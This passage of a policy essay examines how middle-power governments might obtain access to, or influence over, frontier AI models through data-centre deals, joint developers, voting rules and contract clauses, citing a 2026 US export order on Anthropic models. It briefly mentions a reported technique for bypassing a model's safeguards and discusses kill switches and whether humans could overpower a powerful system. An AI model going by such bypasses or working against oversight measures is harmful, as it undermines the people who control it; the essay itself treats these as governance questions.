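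Cutting the power is a serious threat if the developer or its cloud partner paid for the campus, which would cost roughly $20 billion. But it would also shut down the tenth reserved for the host, and the hospital would lose the older model as well. A smaller penalty is more believable. If the host's share doubled to a fifth until the new model arrived, the developer would lose another $750 million of sales a year and the host's users would have more computing capacity while they waited.

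None of this helps if the developer wants to supply the model and its own government won't let it.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

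A programmer in Seoul and a French student in Boston lost access to Fable 5 because of the order, and an American in Ohio lost it because Anthropic had no quick way to tell the three apart. Foreign companies also lost access. Anthropic's older and less powerful models stayed available everywhere.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites more alarming press accounts, in which an American company warned officials that researchers could unlock the model's full hacking abilities.

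On 26 June, the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, following a review of the security concerns that Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

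Their legal basis was doubtful. The department used a confidential letter telling one company that it now needed a licence. It relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a model remotely is an export at all. The user types a question and receives text, but never sees the weights. The department could reply that distillation lets a determined user copy much of what the model can do. But its own rules let a company give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

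Mayer Brown, a law firm, adds that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote use, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The order was withdrawn a week later, which left open whether the department can issue another.

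### What a promise is worth when Washington can forbid it

In an interview with Reed, who gives the recording date as 19 June, Leicht called the order a red herring. He reasoned that nobody had Fable 5, so Britain had no less access than America did, and an access-parity clause would still have been met. He wants to insure against Washington letting American companies buy a model while keeping it from allies. He thinks security fears will seldom be severe in that case, because otherwise the government would not let the whole American market have the model.

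The exemption for Mythos 5 came a week after he spoke. For four days, American infrastructure operators could use the model while their counterparts in allied countries could not. This would have breached a clause about restricted models, but not one about the general market, since ordinary American customers were waiting too. Access to restricted models matters most to a government worried about attacks on its power stations, but Leicht had already told 80,000 Hours that data centres alone wouldn't secure it and that allies would also have to cooperate on security.

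The June order also casts doubt on the lobbying argument. It took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, many of them American, which gave Anthropic a very strong commercial reason to fight. The company objected publicly on the first day, but it still took 18 days to get both models back. A gigawatt of data centres in Norway would have added little to that incentive. It could matter more in negotiations over exemptions, where Leicht thinks an ally may need only one participant with a reason to speak up for it. However, the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations, and Reed mentioned a WIRED report that the order was partly provoked by Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration reportedly alleged had links to China.

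Forethought suggests that data centres abroad would strengthen a developer against its own government. They would not have done so directly in June, because the order required a licence both for sending the models abroad and for transferring them within a foreign country. It would therefore have covered a copy of Fable 5 already running in Oslo.

No court can make an American company break American law, and most contracts excuse a party whose government forbids it to perform. But the parties can decide in advance who bears the cost if that happens. The developer could agree to refund fees, pay the full price for electricity, provide extra capacity on its older models, apply for a licence within a day and treat the host's users at least as well as any other foreign users. In June, such a contract would have given a host some money and plenty of capacity on older Claude models, but not access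 to Fable 5.

The contract would also need to cover restrictions that are not legally required. On 26 June, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. If the contract excuses only legal prohibitions, a developer that agrees to such a request has to compensate its foreign partners. That would make the promise more valuable to those partners, but developers will try to have requests excused as well to avoid paying compensation.

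### What governments have signed so far

Leicht said in June that no existing data-centre deal guaranteed frontier access, though he has few European examples to draw on. He told 80,000 Hours that Stargate Norway came closest, but that OpenAI pulled back from part of it and the site became largely a Microsoft project. Negotiations had also ended before access looked scarce. OpenAI's partial withdrawal from Norway and its withdrawal from the British project suggest that a developer can easily leave a host country before it has spent much money there.

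In May 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement with Singapore under which it would commit more than S$300 million to the country, according to MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry. The main project is an applied AI laboratory. The agreement differs entirely from the proposed bargain because the developer is paying the state, in return for talent and a presence in the region.

Anthropic signed its own memorandum with the same ministry on 14 October, covering safety, security, the evaluation of models and research on how people adopt AI. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) lists technical exchanges on testing standards and incident response, and reports that neither side attached a sum of money. By then GIC had invested billions in Anthropic and was preparing to become its landlord through Theseus. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the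 region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Organisations there can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work, like organisations anywhere else.

Singapore is the best available test of whether a state's money brings better access, and so far Singapore's money hasn't. The case only partly tests Leicht's bargain, because the first Theseus sites will be mainly in America and Singapore's government can't switch them off.

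Anthropic has similar memoranda with other democracies. The one with Australia covers joint work with the country's AI Safety Institute, shared research on new abilities and risks, and tracking of how industries use AI, as Marketing-Interactive's *Anthropic moves on Australia as AI race with OpenAI heats up* reports. Anthropic (2026) announced a safety memorandum with South Korea's science ministry on 17 June, five days after Washington's order, when nobody in South Korea could use Fable 5.

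A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do, and a court won't enforce it. The leases and power contracts for a data centre do bind the companies that sign them, but the terms are usually secret.

Only the safety memoranda address how models behave, and only through testing. If Singapore's evaluators found that Claude gave dangerous medical advice in Malay, Anthropic would probably correct it in the global model. This kind of influence works best for faults that the developer also wants to fix. The evaluators have no veto, and Anthropic would presumably be less receptive to a complaint that Claude was rude about the government. Australia and South Korea have similar memoranda, so a state doesn't seem to need a sovereign fund that owns shares in the developer to get one.

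The European Union has tried to obtain cooperation by law. Its AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models to inspect them, but it has struggled to get that access, including to Mythos, Constantin reports. A legal right to inspect is formally stronger than a memorandum, but in this case it hasn't produced access much faster.

### Why access is not a say, and why it may matter more

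A perfect access contract gives a state the same model that a US business gets, with the same opinions and refusals. A promise of identical weights protects the state's citizens from a weaker or slanted local version, but it gives the government no grounds to ask for changes. Chatham House warns that countries which align with a superpower may have to accept its standards and values even where these conflict with their own. As access improves, more of a country's schools and offices will depend on a model whose character somebody else chose.

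Leicht thinks this is a smaller danger than losing access to the best models. Criminals and hostile states will attack a country's networks with the best AI they can get, so a defender with last year's model may lose. Companies with better models will undercut those without. If a lead of a few months produces better research, which then extends the lead, the countries left behind could become too poor and weak to influence anything, including AI. A government would therefore be using its bargaining power badly if it got a chatbot to describe its history more politely instead of securing access.

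The size of this effect is uncertain. In the interview that Reed summarises, Leicht concedes that finding a new material a few months early may hardly matter if a factory needs two years to make anything from it. His argument also depends on the best models staying well ahead of cheaper ones that anyone can download. If they don't, the state has given up land and power for something it could soon have had anyway. But the evidence so far supports him. No sovereign funder is known to have changed a global model's answers, while a single letter from Washington cut off all foreign users' access to two models in one evening.

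Forethought accepts the case for access but doubts that access will be enough. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and fears that the United States could then ignore its promises. The second stage of its plan therefore asks for a say over the global model. Forethought argues that middle powers should use whatever leverage they have left to insist that the model refuse to help the United States or China attack them or override their sovereignty. They might also want it trained to keep access equal.

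Forethought acknowledges that the United States could retrain or replace such a system, so a binding promise would mean permanently giving an AI political and military power, which Americans might find insane. It also expects other countries to struggle to verify the promise, because examining the system's training would not tell them whether humans could still overpower it later. Middle powers lose leverage as the American lead grows, so Forethought wants them to start early with smaller demands, such as access to the governing documents of the powerful models that the US government uses and a rule that military AI must obey international law.

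## A frontier developer owned jointly by several states

Forethought's plan would leave middle powers relying on American promises about an American model. They could instead fund their own developer, with a founding charter that gives each government a vote on how the models behave. Saudi Arabia is trying to build a frontier developer alone with Humain, but Humain's model is well behind the frontier, so most proposals call for several states to pool their money.

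### The 2025 Blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computing capacity, but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The paper doesn't list the member states, though most of the computing capacity it counts is European.

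Their economic case depends on the difference between training a model and running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter statement of the same case, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it. If ten countries split the cost of a training run equally, each would pay a tenth and could then run its own copies within its borders.

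The partnership would pool computing power that governments already own or plan to build. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments at over €20 billion. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. They don't give a total budget for the partnership.

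They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a Canadian at Google, whom the partnership would have to persuade to leave.

Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive access and licensing rights in proportion. This arrangement is modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Appointed managers would run a few core research sites under the member states' oversight. Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions without long searches for consensus, but they propose no voting rule.

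They also don't explain how members would settle the model's values. This is a serious gap, because one of their complaints about imported models is that foreign developers decide which behaviour to reinforce and which to suppress. The closest they come to an answer is suggesting that members share the first, general stage of training and leave post-training to their own companies. Since post-training sets most of a model's character, each country could then have a localised version with the character it wanted, but the governments would still have no agreed way to influence a common model.

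### Plans with and without the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led partnership with private companies and allies such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Canada. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which places partner countries in three tiers according to how much they pay. Countries in higher tiers get more technology, more contracts and earlier access to the aircraft.

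Belfield considers requiring unanimous decisions, giving each state one vote, and using the system of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which gives every member some basic votes and adds more for money. He expects the United States to reject all three, since each could produce deadlock or leave it outvoted. He thinks it would more likely consult its allies and then decide alone. The allies could complain or withdraw, but the computing clusters would be in the United States under American guard. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

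Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a compromise modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which states jointly owned communications satellites. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone, but a fundamental change to the governing document would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding states. The United States could therefore block any such change, but would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders to make one, and New Zealand would count as much as Japan towards those five.

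Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to "kill switches" in the data centres and splitting the encrypted weights among these states. These measures would help a small member stop the United States from taking over the project, but they wouldn't help it change the model's outputs.

Anton Leicht has costed a version without the United States. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the price at about $500 billion over four years:

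| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres using 5–6 GW | $275–300bn |
| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | $80bn |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65bn |
| Buying existing developers such as Mistral and Cohere | $25bn |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the new sites open | $25bn |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13bn |
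| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3bn |

Leicht's likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome later. A small group of star researchers would run the developer like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior politician, a "project czar", to warn the researchers when they were close to doing something the government would not allow. Other countries could buy guaranteed access without full voting rights. Leicht doesn't propose a rule for votes on the model's values, so governments would probably use the czars to press their wishes.

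### Five states vote on the governing document

Suppose five states fund Leicht's project. State A pays 40%, or $200 billion, B pays 25%, C pays 15%, and D and E pay 10% each. The governing document forbids the model from helping armed forces choose targets, and A wants to remove the ban. The table shows the smallest groups of states that could pass or block the change if every state votes.

| Rule | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
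|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes, weighted by payment | A and B; A and C; A, D and E; or B, C, D and E | A and any other state; or B and C with either D or E |
| Two-thirds of votes, weighted by payment | A and B with any other state; or A, C, D and E | A alone; B and any other state; or C, D and E |
| One vote per state, simple majority | Any three states | Any three states |
| One vote per state, two-thirds majority | Any four states | Any two states |

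A larger contribution doesn't always give a state more influence. Under a weighted simple majority, A can win a vote with the support of either B or C, so B has no more influence than C although it pays $50 billion more. Under the weighted two-thirds rule, A and B together have 65% of the votes, just short of the 66.7% they need. Any one of the three smaller states can make up the difference, so C is worth no more to them as an ally than D. If A's share rose to 42% at D's expense, A and B could rewrite the document by themselves.

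If each state has one vote and decisions require a simple majority, states C, D and E can outvote the two states that supply 65% of the money. State A would be unlikely to invest $200 billion on those terms.

A two-thirds rule also makes the first version of the document very important. If that version bans help with targeting, A needs allies to lift the ban, but if it permits such help, A can block any later ban alone. A should therefore bargain hardest over the original text, and the smaller states should do the same while A still needs their signatures.

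### Who deserves a say

Payment is a reasonable basis for dividing control because the states that pay also bear the losses. If the project fails, A's taxpayers lose $200 billion, while a country that waited can buy someone else's model. If governments get no control in return for their money, they also have good reason to wait, and then nobody builds the developer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a more open version, in which an American company develops AGI and sells shares to investors worldwide, including individuals and sovereign funds. People whose governments would never be admitted to a group of rich allies could at least buy a small stake.

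But giving states a say based on how much they pay favours rich states. A wealthy monarchy could buy influence over what a model tells people in a poor democracy, which is the worry about many of the Gulf deals.

The best argument for counting the people affected is that a model's mistakes affect countries that paid nothing. Belfield mentions the view that everyone in the world bears some of the risk from AI and so should share the benefits. The same reasoning supports giving them a share of control. If D had 300 million people and the other four states had 200 million between them, votes by population would let D change the document alone under a simple majority, even though it paid only a tenth of the cost.

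Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) objects that states could manipulate a rule that weights votes by population. After AGI, a country might multiply its population quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote the rest. Forethought therefore prefers fixed weights. A more immediate problem is that governments cast the votes, so a dictator could get 300 million votes while his subjects had no say in how he used them.

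The main argument for democratic standing is that a government voters can remove has a better claim to speak for them, and that several such governments can check one another if one turns authoritarian. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

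Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about another ten. This is a reasonable way to think about the range of moral views represented, but it doesn't give a farmer in Bangladesh a good reason why Canadians have a vote on the model and she doesn't.

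A test of democratic standing can also shift power between the states that pass it. If E is an absolute monarchy and the charter lets it pay but not vote, A and B have 65 of the remaining 90 votes, or 72%. That is enough to change the document under the weighted two-thirds rule. C and D could have blocked A and B with E's help, but now they cannot, even though both passed the test. Their votes still matter if B opposes a change, because A, C and D together also have 65 votes.

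Payment seems the weakest of these grounds for a say over values. It gives a fair claim to profits and computing time, but governments want a joint developer partly because they don't want foreign investors shaping what their citizens read. Democratic standing is a better test for membership, and the interests of people outside the group deserve particular weight when a change could expose them to harm. In practice, payment will probably matter most, because the states with the money can refuse to sign. Forethought's double threshold at least prevents the largest payer from acting alone, and its plan reserves a tenth of the shares for all countries in good standing, with half of that tenth divided by population.

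### What the money would buy at 2026 prices

The Blueprint's resources are too small to keep a developer at the frontier. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of about $41 billion per gigawatt, the $20.6 billion cluster projected for 2028 would provide about half a gigawatt. Anthropic had around 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Chatham House notes that the EU's €20 billion is about 5% of the sum announced for Stargate.

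Costs have also risen faster than Abecassis and colleagues projected. They expected the leading cluster of 2026 to cost $5.7 billion to build, but Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute in one quarter of that year. They mention in their notes that Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while they projected about $1.1 billion.

They acknowledge that the partnership would probably need much more investment to keep up, but argue that clever design can replace some of the spending. Their examples are the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. Leicht replies that the famously low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run. A developer also needs chips for failed experiments, for post-training and for the AI agents that write its code.

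Leicht's budget of $500 billion over four years is more realistic. It is about the right scale for one frontier developer, since Anthropic has $451.6 billion of obligations due before the end of 2030. Leicht warns that his figures could be well off, and told Reed in June that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, which would bring the price to roughly $600 billion by December 2026. He thinks rich democracies could afford this but that no treasury would happily buy its share, since the project has no clear customers. As a partial remedy, Brookings suggests that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from one another's AI companies.

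Leicht rejects the idea of a cheaper developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington keeps the best models for itself, a weaker one won't protect anyone, and if Washington shares them, importing is cheaper. This argument holds for military and economic power, but a government that mainly cares about a model's character could accept a less capable one, because a school assistant doesn't need the most advanced hacking skills. The government would still have to get people to use the weaker model, and Emirati officials apparently prefer ChatGPT to their country's own model.

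### Whether the members could agree

Rich democracies would probably agree on most of a governing document, since they all want a model that tells the truth and refuses to help terrorists. They would disagree on a few questions where even a compromise means taking a position.

Japan and South Korea, for example, both claim a group of islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. A typical developer would have its model present both claims. South Korea, which controls the islets, maintains that there is no dispute, so its government might see this answer as a concession to Japan. If each state had one vote, three countries with no interest in the islets could decide how the model answers, perhaps in exchange for votes on something else.

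With separate post-training, the model could give one answer to users in South Korea and another to users in Japan. The developer would still need an answer for users elsewhere, such as a student in Brazil, and each government would discover that it had funded a model that gives the other country's citizens the opposite of the government's own view.

Leicht's smaller coalition avoids this dispute, but the EU could not cast its vote until its 27 governments agreed on a position, and they disagree about abortion, migration and much else.

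### Dependence on American chips

A joint developer that excluded the United States would still need American hardware. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that "sufficient computing power" means American-made chips in practice, and that the European machines they count depend on continued access to those chips. Leicht doubts that Washington would stop allies from using Fable 5 and then let Nvidia sell them millions of chips to build their own version. The developer would also need American coding agents at first, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models to build rival models.

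Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the member states, they would stop supplying things that American chip production needs, such as ASML's machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Washington might retaliate over trade or defence, or buy off one member at a time. Leicht gives the example of Washington offering Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls.

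Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj notes that ASML has so far given Europe almost no leverage, because the United States can retaliate in too many other areas. guywj proposes that middle powers first combine their strengths in the chip supply chain and use them to bargain for access. If the alliance broke up, its members would have found this out without spending $500 billion. If it held but Washington still refused access, they could then build their own model together. This order makes sense, particularly since Winter-Levy (2026) finds in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that supply-chain leverage is useful in almost every likely future.

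Ownership would still make the dependence less dangerous. The US government cut off Fable 5 in one evening, but chips already installed in Finland would keep running a model whose weights the members owned. Without replacement chips, the developer would fall behind gradually. The United States would lead Belfield's partnership, so the partnership would have no trouble getting chips, but its other members would have little control over the model's values.

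### Progress since the Blueprint

No group of states has founded a frontier developer. Canada and Germany have come closest. Their Digital Alliance of December 2025 listed computing infrastructure and frontier AI among possible areas of cooperation, according to the AI Governance Tracker. On 14 February 2026 they signed a joint declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The declaration is a statement of intent and does not establish a shared budget or a vote on a model's values.

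Private companies have moved faster. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, April 2026) covers a deal between the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The resulting developer has roots in two middle powers, but shareholders own it rather than states. Leicht would buy such companies for their staff and data, but considers them too far behind to lead the project.

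Countries have also pooled computers to run a model that already exists. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes how organisations in Switzerland, Austria, Singapore and elsewhere share the work of answering questions put to Apertus, an open Swiss model.

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, point middle powers away from a joint model, arguing that they should compete to put frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. Britain has offered to work with France, Germany and Canada, but on AI security rather than a joint model. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said this should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

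## Contract terms that would grant or block a say over behaviour

To get a say over a model's behaviour, a government that doesn't want to found its own developer has to bargain with an existing one. No published compute deal contains a clause about how a model behaves, but lawyers could write one, and other industries have already tried most of the terms it would need. The clause's effect would depend a lot on who has the right to enforce it. If only the fund and the developer can, and both prefer to keep quiet about a breach, the breach may never have any consequences.

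### Terms that would grant a say

The weakest useful term would require the developer to warn the fund before changing a model's behaviour, perhaps 30 days before release. The fund could sue if no warning came, but it would struggle to prove a financial loss. The developer could also comply narrowly by reporting changes to its governing document but not to its training data. Even so, a month's warning would let the fund complain in private before anyone else knew of the change. Warnings that included technical secrets might bring a small stake under review by CFIUS.

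A right to be consulted also requires the developer to listen to the fund. A judge can check that the developer sent a draft and held a meeting, but can't easily tell whether anyone took the fund's comments seriously. The developer can consult after it has made up its mind. The fund can also abuse the right by withholding its next payment until it gets an answer it likes.

Anthropic already consults some outsiders without being paid for it. It describes conversations with religious, philosophical and cultural communities about the moral formation of AI, and hopes they might inform Claude's constitution and the values it trains Claude to have. The main advantage of a contractual right is that Anthropic could not end the conversations at will.

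A clause letting the state adapt a local version of the model would list what it may change (the system prompt, the filters, perhaps some extra training) and set limits on those changes, as OpenAI's localisation rules do. The developer can enforce the limits because it holds the weights and can suspend the service. But a ministry could get round them by putting the model inside its own app and using a second model, which the developer never sees, to rewrite the answers.

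A large customer can instead set requirements for model behaviour in its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The agencies enforce the rule by refusing to buy models that don't comply. A developer could comply by making a separate version for the government, or it could apply the same requirements to the model everyone uses, something like the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide.

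A veto is the strongest term, because a court could order the developer not to release a change without the state's consent. The United States wants something similar for its armed forces. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a memorandum directs departments to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system American forces depend on without prior approval. A developer could presumably freeze the military's copy and keep updating the model for everyone else.

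A veto over changes to the global model would give a foreign fund considerable power. For example, the fund could delay the repair of a dangerous fault while it disputed a sentence about its country's monarchy. If the contract mentions only training, the developer might avoid the veto by making the change in the system prompt instead.

### Terms that would block a say

A state-owned fund could promise not to seek influence over how a developer's models behave. The developer would normally enforce this promise, but might hesitate because it wants the fund's money. The fund could also keep the promise while an ambassador made the requests instead. A better contract would treat requests from the state's officials as requests from the fund, and would let someone with no financial interest in the investment enforce the promise, such as the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board.

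Capping the share of computing capacity that any one funder supplies would limit the damage a threat could do. In the Theseus calculation, which uses an imaginary developer, a threat starts to cost the developer more than five years of giving in when the funder houses about a tenth of its compute. A 10% cap would therefore be a sensible starting point. The developer's board could enforce it, or its lenders could, since they have their own reasons to want several suppliers.

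A state could evade the cap by dividing its capacity between companies. Abu Dhabi has G42, Khazna, MGX and Mubadala, so the contract would have to add together all capacity under the same ultimate control. The developer would also be tempted to waive the cap in a shortage, when it matters most. In May 2026, Anthropic rented 300 MW from SpaceX, equal to 15% of all the compute Anthropic had at the start of the year.

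A duty to publish every request to change a model's behaviour would also let people outside the contract react. Google has done something similar since 2010 by publishing figures on governments' requests to remove content. If a listed developer published a false record, its investors could sue and regulators could investigate. A funder could evade the duty by pressing for changes without making anything that looks like a request. The developer might also publish only totals, which would show, for example, that a government had asked for four changes but not what they were.

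### Two sample clauses

A consultation clause might read:

> The Developer shall send the Fund any material change to its governing document 30 days before the change takes effect, and shall consider written comments that the Fund sends within 15 days. The Developer alone decides on the change and shall publish the comments with it.

A clause against interference might read:

> Neither the Fund nor any official of the State that owns it shall request a change in how the Developer's models answer or act, or make money, space, power or permits depend on such a change. The Developer shall publish any such request within 14 days. After a breach, the Fund shall have no vote and shall not join any funding round for two years. The Developer's independent trustees may enforce this clause.

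Suppose a minister says on television that the fund should sell its shares unless the model stops describing an old crackdown as a massacre. The consultation clause has no effect, because the developer hasn't proposed a change. If it proposes one later, readers can compare the fund's published comments with the final text.

The minister has clearly breached the interference clause, and the proof is on video. But the clause would also penalise a minister who only called the model unfair, and politicians often say such things about companies. No fund would accept a penalty for every careless interview, so a realistic version would exempt public criticism that carries no threat. The penalty also suits this case poorly, because a fund that is about to sell its shares has little reason to care about losing its votes.

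A private hint is harder to address in a contract. For example, a fund's managing director might remark at dinner that her board finds the model harsh about the royal family and will decide on Thursday whether to invest $3 billion.

She hasn't asked for anything. The trustees could argue that her remark was in substance a request, but they would first have to hear about it. The executive who must report it wants the $3 billion, and he may honestly believe that nothing reportable happened. The consultation clause could make matters worse by making it normal for the two sides to discuss the model's answers.

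Better drafting would help a little. The contract could require a log of every conversation with a funder about the model's answers, even if no one requested a change. While a funding round is open, it could also bar fundraising staff from discussing the model's character with the staff who shape it. Ten Wall Street firms agreed to a similar separation between their analysts and bankers in 2003, when they paid about $1.4 billion to settle regulators' accusations that analysts had praised companies to win banking business from them.

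Finally, suppose the host state makes it an offence for an AI system on its territory to insult state institutions. The developer complies by adding a local filter. Since it hasn't changed its governing document, it doesn't have to consult anyone. The state can argue that passing a law that applies to everyone doesn't count as making a request. Even if the trustees won that argument, the developer would still have to obey the law or leave.

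The contract could let the developer leave without paying the remaining rent. It could also require the developer to challenge the law in court. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have made a similar commitment to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. Such a promise is more useful where the courts are independent of the government.

### What happened when newspapers tried this

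Newspapers have long had owners with political interests, and their reporting loses much of its value if readers think the owner dictates it. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, for about $5 billion. The Bancroft family, which controlled most of the votes at Dow Jones, worried that Murdoch would interfere, so the sale included an editorial agreement. Under the agreement, News Corporation needed the approval of a new committee of five outsiders to appoint or dismiss the Journal's managing editor and two other senior editors.

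The agreement was tested in April 2008, four months after the sale closed, when the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned. The committee complained that News Corporation had violated the agreement by not informing it earlier. Brauchli said that new owners should choose their own editor. The committee could veto dismissals, but Brauchli had agreed to go. It then approved Robert Thomson, a former editor of Murdoch's London Times, as his successor.

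In 2015 the Journal exposed Theranos, a blood-testing company in which Murdoch had invested about $125 million. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had asked him to stop the story, but he refused. This is good evidence that a financial interest doesn't always corrupt the product. It is weaker evidence that the agreement worked, because Murdoch himself decided not to interfere.

Reuters has stronger protection, at least on paper. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a separate company, whose directors act as trustees. They defend principles dating from 1941, which require Reuters to remain free from bias and never to pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. If someone they haven't approved builds up a large stake (the thresholds are 15% and 30% of the votes), the trustees can use that share to outvote them.

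When the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the Thomson family's holding company was to own about 53% of the combined business, far above Reuters' limit on any single shareholder's stake. The trustees approved the deal after the holding company promised to support the Reuters Trust Principles. They are not known to have used their founders share to stop a bidder, though its existence may have discouraged some.

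The Founders Share has an advantage over the Dow Jones agreement because a rule in a company's constitution binds everyone who later buys shares, while a contract binds only those who sign it. MGX could buy Anthropic shares on Nasdaq without signing anything, so the sample clause against interference would bind it only if it had signed a separate contract with Anthropic. Anthropic would have to put the clause in its charter to bind every shareholder.

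But a state can avoid ownership rules altogether by subsidising a company instead of buying shares in it. Declassified papers, which Reuters reported on in 2020, show that the British government secretly subsidised Reuters' news services in the Middle East and Latin America around 1970, and used the BBC to conceal the payments. Officials expected their influence to come from Reuters' willingness to consult them and listen to their views. The principles of 1941 didn't prevent the arrangement, though Reuters said in 2020 that the arrangement had not been in keeping with them.

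A sovereign fund's position is closer to this secret subsidy than to Murdoch's purchase. Murdoch bought the whole company and could replace its editor. A fund with 1% or 2% of Anthropic can't dismiss anyone, so a committee that guards appointments would protect against something the fund couldn't do.

The comparison also fails because a model has no single editor, and a change in its training may go unnoticed for months, whereas the appointment of a new editor at the Journal is reported the same day. But researchers can test a model by asking it the same question a thousand times, while nobody can make a newspaper cover the same event again under a different owner.

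### How outsiders could check

A published governing document is the easiest thing to check, since anyone can compare successive versions. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on its vision for Claude, and that it aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with the document. A secret instruction to flatter Qatar would therefore contradict a public statement. But comparing versions reveals only what the developer chose to write down, so it would miss a slant introduced through training examples.

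Testing can show whether a local version of a model favours the government more than the global version does. A researcher would put the same questions to both in the same language and have judges score the answers without knowing which version produced them. Suppose the global version's answers favour the government half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a local version whose answers do so 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the researcher needs about 390 answers from each version. If the local version's answers do so only 55% of the time, she needs about 1,570. These sample sizes are enough only if the answers are independent, so 390 rewordings of a single question wouldn't be enough.

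Testing a model takes few resources if an outside tester can get access to it. She cannot use a ministry's internal assistant unless a contract gives outside testers an account.

The comparison also fails if the developer has changed the global model, because both versions may have changed in the same way. A researcher then needs the before-and-after test described for Anthropic's funding rounds. Suppose favourable answers about the investor states rise from 40% to 52%, while those about similar states with no stake rise from 41% to 44%. Answers have become more favourable to governments in general, but 9 of the 12 points are specific to the investors. That would justify looking at the developer's internal records, which an outside researcher can't do, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had asked for the change. Developers retire old models, so somebody has to collect the earlier answers while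 those models are still available.

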